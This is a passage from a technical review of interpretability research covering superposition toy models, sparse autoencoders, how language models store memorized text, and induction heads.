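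Sparse features rarely collide like this. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 90% of the inputs that contain any active feature contain exactly one. The pentagon in the table has a squared error of about 0.06, averaged over all inputs. A network that gave A and B a dimension each and always output the average value for the other three features would have an error of about 0.14. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's error rises to about 1.18, while the other network's error is only 0.75.

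Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with the formula

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so five features use up exactly two dimensions. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, such as 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions and 2/3 for triangles.

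Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. A network that handles each input separately needs two neurons per input, so 40 neurons could handle only 20. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network used superposition to handle more features than it had neurons.

### What the toy model leaves out

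These networks had unlimited training data, and Elhage and colleagues note that superposition remains the best solution for sparse features even with infinite data. Doubts about transfer therefore come from the toy models' simplicity rather than from overfitting. In the main experiments the features are independent, whereas in real text some words and ideas regularly occur together. Except in the absolute-value experiment, the network is trained only to reproduce its input, so training doesn't reward arranging features in a way that would help with a further task. The researchers also chose the features, so they could check every direction against the right answer, but nobody has a list of the correct features for a language model.

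Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with neurons that respond to several unrelated features. They were much less sure about the geometry, which they said seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly specific to the toy model.

### Overlap and the loss of language models

Liu and colleagues used the toy model to explain scaling laws, the predictable curves along which a language model's loss falls as the model gets larger. They gave the toy features unequal frequencies, like those of words in a language, and found that weight decay controls the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented the most common features and dropped the others. With a reversed version that pushes each direction towards length 1, it represented nearly all the features, but they overlapped.

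These two regimes have different scaling laws. When a network drops features, its loss depends on how often the dropped features occur, so the shape of the curve depends on the data. When it represents all of them, most of the loss comes from overlap, which depends mainly on geometry. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For the pentagon, the interference is 3/8. When there are many more features than dimensions, it is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, or the network's width. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference, and in the toy model this held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

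To test this in language models, Liu and colleagues analysed four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the model's output. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with

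L = C / m^α + L₀

where C is a constant and L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on the size of the model, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The toy model predicts that α is 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size, where the toy model predicts 50%. From published results on the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred a similar value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

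The overlap measurements are good evidence that superposition occurs in language models, at least among tokens. The fit is weaker evidence that superposition causes the scaling law. Wider models in these families also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from what those layers do. They argue that this part and the rest should shrink at a similar rate, but did not measure them separately. They also don't know why language models reach strong superposition without the reversed weight decay. Training several language models with the same width and depth but different amounts of superposition would test the causal claim more directly.

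A later toy experiment narrows the prediction. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active at a time on average. Below a critical width, the networks left some features out entirely, although no feature was more useful than any other. The loss fell as 1/m only above that width, which grows roughly in proportion to

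E × log(n / E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. The fit by Liu and colleagues suggests that the open models are wide enough to represent all their tokens. It does not show that they represent every concept that would help them predict text, since nobody knows n or E for concepts.

### Overlap between related features

In the pentagon, an output of 0.62 for B is a mistake when only A and C are active, but it would be a good guess if B usually occurred with A and C. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) showed that networks use overlap to make such guesses when their features are correlated as they are in real text.

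A later study trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues on Wikipedia. Each input was a list of ones and zeros recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The word "Beatles" was too rare for the network to give it close to a full dimension, and the network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" appeared, because related words, such as the band members' surnames, raised the output for it. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU helped suppress a false output.

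Sharing directions in this way allows smaller weights than relying on the ReLU to filter out interference. With the ReLU, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared lengths is about equal to the number of features. If the network relies on correlations instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. Weight decay should therefore favour sharing, and Prieto and colleagues found that it did. With 200 dimensions, related words such as sports terms or names formed clear clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay made them clear again. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, weight decay instead made networks drop features, probably because the features were independent and gave the networks no correlations to use.

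The same mechanism produced a circle of months. January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August, and the directions for the months followed the same order. The directions for seasonal words were close to those for their months, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Other researchers had already found similar clusters and circles in language models, which the original toy model did not predict. Elhage and colleagues had tested some correlated features and found, for example, that correlated pairs can end up side by side, but their artificial correlations were much simpler than those in text.

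This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but, as Feucht and colleagues found, does not use that circle to add months. If the circle only reflects which months occur together in text, there is no reason to expect the model to calculate with it.

The circles in networks that learn modular addition need a different explanation, because the training data contain each pair of numbers only once and so have no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one of these networks and found that it relied on the circles to calculate. It got 94% of the sums right when they kept only the directions that make up the circles, and 3% when they removed those directions. Two circles can therefore look the same but have different functions, and researchers have to intervene on the network to tell them apart.

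The geometry also depends on how many dimensions the network has. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the circle of months disappeared and the months became nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be decoded without a ReLU, but another 4,073 needed one. The evidence about language models is indirect, because these networks ignore word order and don't predict the next token. Prieto and colleagues reproduced shapes found in language models but did not test whether the shapes have the same cause there.

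### Connections that have no function

Overlapping features also make it harder to read a network's weights. The pentagon network only has to copy each feature to its own output, yet WᵀW contains a weight of 0.31 from A to B and one of −0.81 from A to C. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls these interference weights. They affect the output, but they are a side effect of squeezing features together, and they increase the loss or at best leave it unchanged. A researcher who tried to work out the circuit from the weights would find many connections with no function.

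To separate the two kinds of weight, Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights and data samples. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model found a similar pattern, which suggests that interference weights occur in real models too.

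In the simplest toy model, a researcher could ignore the small weights. Olah and colleagues then built a network that had to reproduce a more complicated set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions, and many of its interference weights were as large as useful ones. A more reliable test is to remove a weight and measure how much the loss rises, but the number of weights to test grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features and worry that they will need billions. They tried tests that need less computation, such as measuring a weight's average effect, which looked promising in the toy model.

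Researchers can avoid much of the problem by explaining one output at a time. Anthropic designed its circuit tracing partly for this reason. Its account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 covers that one prompt. But showing that a model will never deceive its users requires an account that covers all inputs. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to such an account.

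Olah and colleagues think that researchers who study a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced, partly because attackers might exploit these weights. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy model, its vulnerability to adversarial examples (small input changes chosen to cause errors) more than tripled. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

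### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is the sum of a few overlapping directions, a second network may be able to recover them. This is the idea behind the sparse autoencoder. It converts an activation h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h by adding up one direction for each active entry. In a common version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

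where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. Other versions fix the number of active entries instead. Researchers treat each entry as a candidate feature and work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

The method produced recognizable features in small transformers, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers soon applied it to much larger models. Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026) summarizes the best-known case. Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others related to deception, sycophancy or bias. The researchers could also steer the model's behaviour using the features.

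The toy model predicts understandable features, but finding them doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the variables the model actually uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, erasing what the models had learned, then trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe the features. They measured how well these descriptions predicted where each feature would be active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random and trained transformers were similar.

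This is possible because text is sparse and structured before a model processes it, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. When Heap and colleagues destroyed the structure by replacing the token embeddings with fresh noise at every position, the scores fell almost to chance. Fourier spikes are misleading for a similar reason, since a list of how often numbers occur in text has them too.

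In random transformers, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, but in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Autoencoders therefore do find some features that result from learning, but an average interpretability score does not show which ones.

### Tests with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. The model was Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. In one version, the autoencoder's directions were fixed at random values and the rest was trained. This autoencoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations at one setting, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Yet both kinds reached an accuracy of 0.70 in a test of how well a single feature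 can identify a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match a given concept by chance.

In another version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. This autoencoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary one. It did at least as well on a causal test, which changed one fact about a city, such as its country, while keeping others the same.

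This second result is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder can still learn a lot. Fixing the directions completely is a better test, and it lowered the score for causal editing from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual metrics, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders in general.

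They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations were built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so they fitted the superposition picture exactly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43%. The autoencoders missed the rarely active features, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most.

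When all the features were equally common, the best type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of active entries, which Korznikov and colleagues had set to the true value of 20. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports another artificial experiment, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when researchers allowed 50 active entries instead of 20, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

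Sparse autoencoders also rely on an assumption from the original toy model, that overlap is only a side effect of compression. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish overlap that only saves space from overlap that reflects a relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. An autoencoder that returns seven separate directions for the days does not record how the days are related. This omission matters more if Prieto and colleagues are right that much of the overlap in language models reflects which words occur together.

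### Simpler methods and current uses

Researchers often know in advance which concept they want to detect or change, so they don't need a full list of features. They can subtract the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and use the difference as a direction. A survey of 138 sparse autoencoder studies by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language. This method scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

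Results on classification tasks are mixed. Some studies found that classifiers based on sparse autoencoders outperformed those based on a model's ordinary activations. In another study, much of this advantage disappeared when researchers used a stronger classifier on the ordinary activations. The survey concludes that a feature can be useful even if it plays no part in the model's computation, so success at a task is not evidence that a feature is part of a circuit.

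Developers still use sparse autoencoders, mainly to find things they did not know to look for. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI compares a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning. Researchers first make a short list of the features whose activity changed most, then investigate those. In at least one study of model organisms, however, sparse autoencoders gave no useful signal.

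Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls the method valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model represents that someone is testing it. But it notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. When the model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the new autoencoder's most active feature was about incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary one mostly produced features for digits and arithmetic. A language model judge preferred the new features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the new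 features, compared with 95% for the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text.

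## How memorized examples are stored

Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks new artificial examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorize. Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed list of examples to find out what it stores when it overfits. They were thinking of language models, which could use one neuron to recognize each memorized passage but would soon run out of neurons. Superposition should work much better. A model reproduces only one passage at a time, so the directions for different passages can overlap without interfering.

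### Training examples in place of features

Each example had 10,000 features. A feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example had about ten nonzero features. Henighan and colleagues then scaled every example to length 1. Two examples rarely shared a nonzero feature, so they were almost perpendicular. The network had to compress each example into two dimensions and then rebuild it.

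The network compresses each training example X to a point on a plane, h = WX. With few training examples, these points formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner, while the feature directions, which had formed a pentagon in the earlier work, looked like noise. With many examples, the network represented about five features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern.

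Henighan and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each example gets by adapting the formula for features:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all T training examples. With T = 5, each example gets 2/5 of a dimension, as each feature in the pentagon did. In a polygon with T corners, each example gets 2/T of a dimension, and the networks trained on small datasets followed this rule.

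As with the pentagon of features, the ReLU, a negative bias and longer vectors counteract the interference, and here they allow the network to store the examples exactly. If the examples share no features, the squared length of each vector has to be

1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

This rises from about 1.4 for five examples to 46 for thirty, because the corners get closer together. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of perpendicular examples in two dimensions. In the trained networks, the vectors were longest at around 30 examples and became much shorter as the dataset grew further.

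Henighan and colleagues use the term "data-point feature" for a direction that represents one training example. They propose that networks memorize and overfit when they use data-point features instead of features that many examples share. They call this theory "naive", expect it to be too simple, and say the most obvious open question is whether it applies to real models at all.

### How many examples it takes to learn general features

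The article includes replications by two outside researchers. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. The disordered middle regime began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the error on new data there reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences, though the team suspected that a training setting differed. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and found similar shapes and a rise in error between the first and third regimes. The rise also occurred with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers. The transition therefore seems to occur regularly in such networks, but the dataset size at which it happens is much less certain.

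Jermyn also tested two explanations for the threshold. One was that memorization fails when weight decay prevents the network from making its vectors long enough. If so, stronger weight decay should lower the threshold, but it had no visible effect. Varma and colleagues had likewise found that the strength of weight decay does not change the dataset size at which a network reverts to memorization.

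The results better fitted the other explanation, that a network can separate two features only after training on them in several different combinations. Across networks with very different sparsity, general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data. In the original setup this takes about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two reported thresholds. The pattern was less clean in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

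In another experiment, Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network learned four general features instead of five and used the remaining direction for the repeated example. Two or three repetitions were not enough to produce this mixture. Of all these toy networks, this one is the most like a language model, which is trained on most of its text about once and on some passages many times. If language models work the same way, a passage they can recite should have its own direction, and removing that direction should stop the recitation without affecting much else.

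### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a similar separation in a model's weights. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. It is usually high for a single memorized example, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reproducing the example exactly. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many texts reverses this. If 1,000 texts depend on one direction in the weights, each with a curvature of 2, and one memorized text depends on another direction with a curvature of 100, the average curvature is 2 for the shared direction and 0.1 for the other. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those the model needs only for particular memorized texts.

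To estimate the curvature of a layer, they found the main directions of the activations that enter it and of the gradients at its output. Each pair of directions defines one component of the weights. Its curvature is roughly the average squared activation times the average squared gradient along those directions. In three layers of the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2, they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

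The edit reduced the share of memorized passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that trains the model on a list of passages to forget left it able to complete 6.0% of passages of the same kind, but 60% of the quotations. The edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, which means it predicted that text less well.

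Its effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost the most accuracy on rarer kinds of fact. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

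These results show that OLMo-2 depends on narrowly used weights for recitation, but not that those weights store examples. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether arithmetic suffers because the model memorized particular sums or because exact calculation needs specialized weights that other tasks rarely use. Weights can be both specialized and general, as in the 28 neurons that do most of the addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Curvature also separates memorized text from other text only partially. At one layer of OLMo-2, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text.

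Exact recitation is also a strict test, because a single wrong token counts as failure. If an edit left each token with a 93% chance of being right, the model would recite a 48-token passage correctly only about 3% of the time. The quotations are better evidence of a specific effect, because the model had to produce only eight tokens of each.

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the memorized random label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It had never received the true labels of these images, so it had kept a general way of recognizing them as well as the memorized answers.

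### Wrong answers built on right ones

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined how memorization and generalization coexist in small transformers. The researchers trained one network to add four-digit numbers and another to answer two-hop questions about invented people. In both training sets, 5% of the answers were wrong, and the networks could learn those only by memorizing them.

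The addition network learned the rule before it memorized the mislabelled sums in its training data, which is the opposite order from grokking. One of these sums gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the network was giving the correct first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen their correct answers. It memorized the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and it remained nearly perfect on new sums.

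The network still computed the correct answer after it had memorized the wrong one. With the logit lens, Du and colleagues could read the correct first digit from the next-to-last layer for about half of the mislabelled sums, and the memorized digit for about 10%. In the final layer, they could read the correct digit for roughly 0% and the memorized digit for roughly 100%.

When Du and colleagues removed information about the bridge from the two-hop network's activations, the memorized wrong answer became less likely, so the network had not simply linked that answer directly to the question. The effect was smaller than on correct answers, and switching off important attention heads gave a similar result. Correct reasoning broke down when one necessary piece of information was missing, but a memorized answer drew on several pieces, so it faded more gradually than it would have in a lookup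 table with a single key for each answer.

Individual neurons show how the addition network made exceptions for memorized sums. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The second range includes 3536 + 4028 = 7564, which the training data mislabeled as 6108. Once the network had memorized this wrong answer, the neuron's response to that sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern remained largely the same. When Du and colleagues replaced the neuron activations in a higher layer with those from before memorization, the memorized answers mostly disappeared and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

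In these networks, memorization depends on the general computation and corrects its result. The corrections have to distinguish 3536 + 4028 from similar sums, so the network must contain something specific to that example. Small changes in many neurons could add up to a data-point feature, but Du and colleagues did not test whether these changes form a single direction. Wrong answers are also unusual to memorize, because they contradict a rule the network has learned. Real text mostly follows the rules of its language, so a model's general knowledge should help it reproduce a memorized passage.

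### Memorized text in a controlled experiment

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured this help directly. They continued training two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but added a set of new passages to one copy's data at regular intervals. The other copy was a control that showed what the model would have done without those passages.

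In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages that its twin had memorized, so the twin had to store only part of each passage. Models from later in pretraining memorized longer stretches, and passages in normal word order were usually easier to memorize than shuffled ones. Both results suggest that a model uses what it has learned about language to memorize text.

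Memorization also required repetition, as in Jermyn's toy network. After a single exposure, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a normal passage, and fewer when the same training step included more other text. Huang and colleagues also looked at passages that the model seemed to have memorized from very few occurrences. More than half followed a template, such as a standard legal notice, and the prompt usually contained the variable parts. Others were near-copies of more common text or simple patterns such as number sequences.

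Next, they copied activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the control. To find out whether the memorizing model needed special weights in a given layer, they compared two ways of doing this. They gave the control either the output of the other model's layer, or only the input to that layer, so that the control had to process it with its own weights. They then calculated

R = (p_input − p_none) / (p_output − p_none)

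where each p is how often the control produced the next memorized token, and p_none is the result when the layer receives neither. Suppose the control produces the token 50% of the time with the output, 34% with the input and 10% with neither. Then R is 24/40, or 60%, so the control's own weights do 60% of that layer's work.

R was above 50% in most layers and around 30% in a few of the lowest. Copying activations at one layer could make the control produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization is too closely tied to general language ability for researchers to isolate it in particular weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept this interpretation when they review memorization research in *Position*.

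The experiment seems to support a narrower conclusion, that most layers need no special weights to recite a passage. It does not rule out a small store in the lower layers, where R was lowest. The input to a layer comes from the model that memorized the passage, so it may already contain information that lower layers retrieved. The two models also share nearly all their training, so most of their weights should be interchangeable anyway.

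Huang and colleagues provide better evidence against a single direction or trigger for each passage. They tested three methods designed to make a small model forget particular passages, then altered the prompts by starting at a different point in the passage or replacing a word with a similar one. With two of the methods, the share of passages that the model could still recite in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the altered ones. The third method, which removes neurons, was less affected by the altered prompts but often made the model repeat itself.

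### How memories survive further training

A model that has memorized a passage goes on to train on billions of other tokens, which may overwrite what it stored. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how much each kind of training update helps or harms a memory in the Pythia models. They used the relation

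change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × cosine)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on a passage reacts to changes in the weights. The cosine compares the direction of the update with the direction that would most reduce that loss. The update strengthens the memory if the cosine is positive and weakens it if the cosine is negative.

They sampled 32 memorized and 32 unmemorized passages from each of two groups, frequent passages (more than five occurrences in the training data) and rare ones (five or fewer). In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones. Updates from other text opposed the frequent memorized passages, especially in the lower layers, so the model needed repetition to restore them. For rare memorized passages,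 the cosine with other updates was close to zero.

Eichin and colleagues suggest that rare passages survive because the model stores them in a part of its weights that other updates hardly affect. This resembles a data-point feature. But the cosine was also near zero for passages the model had not memorized, so a near-zero cosine is not a sign of separate storage. Based on the toy model, one would also expect frequent passages to get a separate direction more than rare ones, yet the frequent passages conflicted most with the rest of training. The comparison is loose because the toy result is about directions in activations, while the result from Eichin and colleagues is about directions in weights. They also had to simulate the updates from saved checkpoints without the optimizer's full record.

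Pythia memorized text while it was learning the language, whereas a toy network that groks memorizes first and Du and colleagues' toy network learned the rule first. By step 10,000, Pythia already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize, and its scores on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time.

### What it takes to stop a model from reciting

Eichin and colleagues ended almost all recitation of their sampled passages in the 1-billion-parameter model by setting a tiny fraction of its weights to zero. The loss on passages it had not memorized hardly changed, which suggests that the model's general machinery does not produce the memorized text. In models up to this size, changing a single attention head could have the same effect. They did not measure how these changes affected the model's other abilities.

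Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reached a different conclusion about where memorization occurs. They searched for attention heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and removed all of them at once. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random. The table shows the results for GPT-2-XL. A passage counts as recited if the model continues it correctly for 32 tokens.

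| Version of GPT-2-XL | Attention heads left | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Redundant heads removed | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Random heads removed | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads with a different benchmark, they got a different set, but removing it also reduced recitation, by 44% to 94% across three models. They conclude that memorization is distributed across many heads. The random removals complicate this conclusion because they show that recitation also stops when a model is broken. Removing the redundant heads is more informative because it left prediction intact, at least on the benchmark used to choose them.

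The two studies conflict less if a model can need a part to recite text without storing the text there. A single head is unlikely to contain dozens of unrelated passages. It more likely passes on information about the preceding words that the model needs to recite any of them. Eichin and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism of this kind forms in the first layer early in training. Removing that mechanism would stop all recitation, and so would removing enough heads elsewhere.

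Recitation is also easy to interrupt because one wrong token ends an exact match. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the top token's logit exceeded the second token's by an average of 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. Removing the redundant heads reduced these margins to 3.60 and 1.86. The model still favoured the memorized continuation, but it was more likely to get at least one of the 32 tokens wrong. Even without any intervention, Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages on a published list of text that Pythia had memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

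Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, intervened on directions in activations, which brings their work closer to the toy hypothesis. They compared a model with a reference model that had seen less of the text in question. For each token they calculated

ω = log p(model) − log p(reference)

where p is the probability that each model gives to the correct token. Suppose the text is "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is", so ω is close to zero there. If the model gives a digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, ω is about 2.2. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of tokens with the highest values accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal. Models therefore seem to rely on memory much more for some tokens in a passage than for others, which fits the finding that Pythia's control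 model could already predict a quarter of them.

Zhang and colleagues used the tokens with positive values to find pairs of directions. One direction in each pair detects when the model may be reciting, and the other changes the activations to make recitation less likely. The method makes this change only when the first direction's signal is strong enough. On four benchmarks, it reduced recitation about as much as strong existing methods did, often with less harm to other abilities. However, the same few directions worked for many passages, while data-point features would require a different direction for each passage. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their method does not establish that memorized and general computation are separate.

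### Separate directions or general machinery

Most of these experiments used one family of models, so their results may not hold in others. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They switched off attention heads one at a time and identified the 20% that mattered most for reciting text from each domain, such as code or legal documents. In the largest OLMo 3 model, two domains shared an average of 22% of these heads, compared with 11% expected by chance. Only 1.4% of all heads in that model were important in every domain, and the largest Pythia and StarCoder models had no such heads.

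The layers that contained the important heads were similar within a model family but differed between families. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have no universal structure for memorization. Some of the variation may come from the text, because they measured the heads only on memorized passages. A head that matters for reproducing memorized code may matter for predicting any code. But if even large models differ this much, a toy model is unlikely to predict which heads or layers a new model will use for memorization.

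The evidence suggests that language models store a memorized passage mostly in the weights they use for other text, with small additions specific to that passage. Control models that never saw the passage can still predict part of it. Models that memorized it process much of the rest with ordinary weights, and can often recover the passage from an altered prompt. They must also store something specific to the passage, because the control models did not recite it. The toy network that stored one repeated example alongside four general features is therefore a better guide to language models than the networks that stored only examples, although it separated the example from the features more cleanly than language models seem to.

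None of these studies searched a language model for a direction that represents a single passage. Researchers could do this with Huang and colleagues' paired models by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of both copies and looking for features that respond to only one of the inserted passages, and only in the copy that memorized it. If removing such a feature stopped the model from reciting that passage, even from altered prompts, and left the other passages intact, that would be good evidence that language models have data-point features. If no such feature turned up, the autoencoder might have missed it, since autoencoders recover rarely active features poorly even in artificial data.

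## What repeated training data does to induction heads

A language model uses the same weights for memorized passages and other text, so memorizing passages could damage its general mechanisms. The best evidence on this concerns induction heads, which researchers first described in very small models, then found in large ones, and later measured in models trained on some of their text many times.

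### How an induction head works

If a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to continue with "sat". This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the token after it, so the activations at "sat" record that "cat" came just before. The second is the induction head. At the second "cat", it attends to the position whose preceding token was "cat", which is "sat", and raises the logit for "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model does not need to have memorized the phrase.

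Researchers at Anthropic found this circuit in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Ordinary one-layer models never form it, because the induction head needs information written by a head in an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that a head could also use information about the preceding token. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text, as the explanation predicts.

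Circuits are harder to trace through the weights of larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and raise that token's logit. Such heads formed in models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same principle.

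This is one of the clearest cases of transfer from a toy model. It may have helped that the two-layer models were toys only in size and architecture. They learned to predict text, as large models do, whereas the networks that add numbers modulo 113 learned an artificial task.

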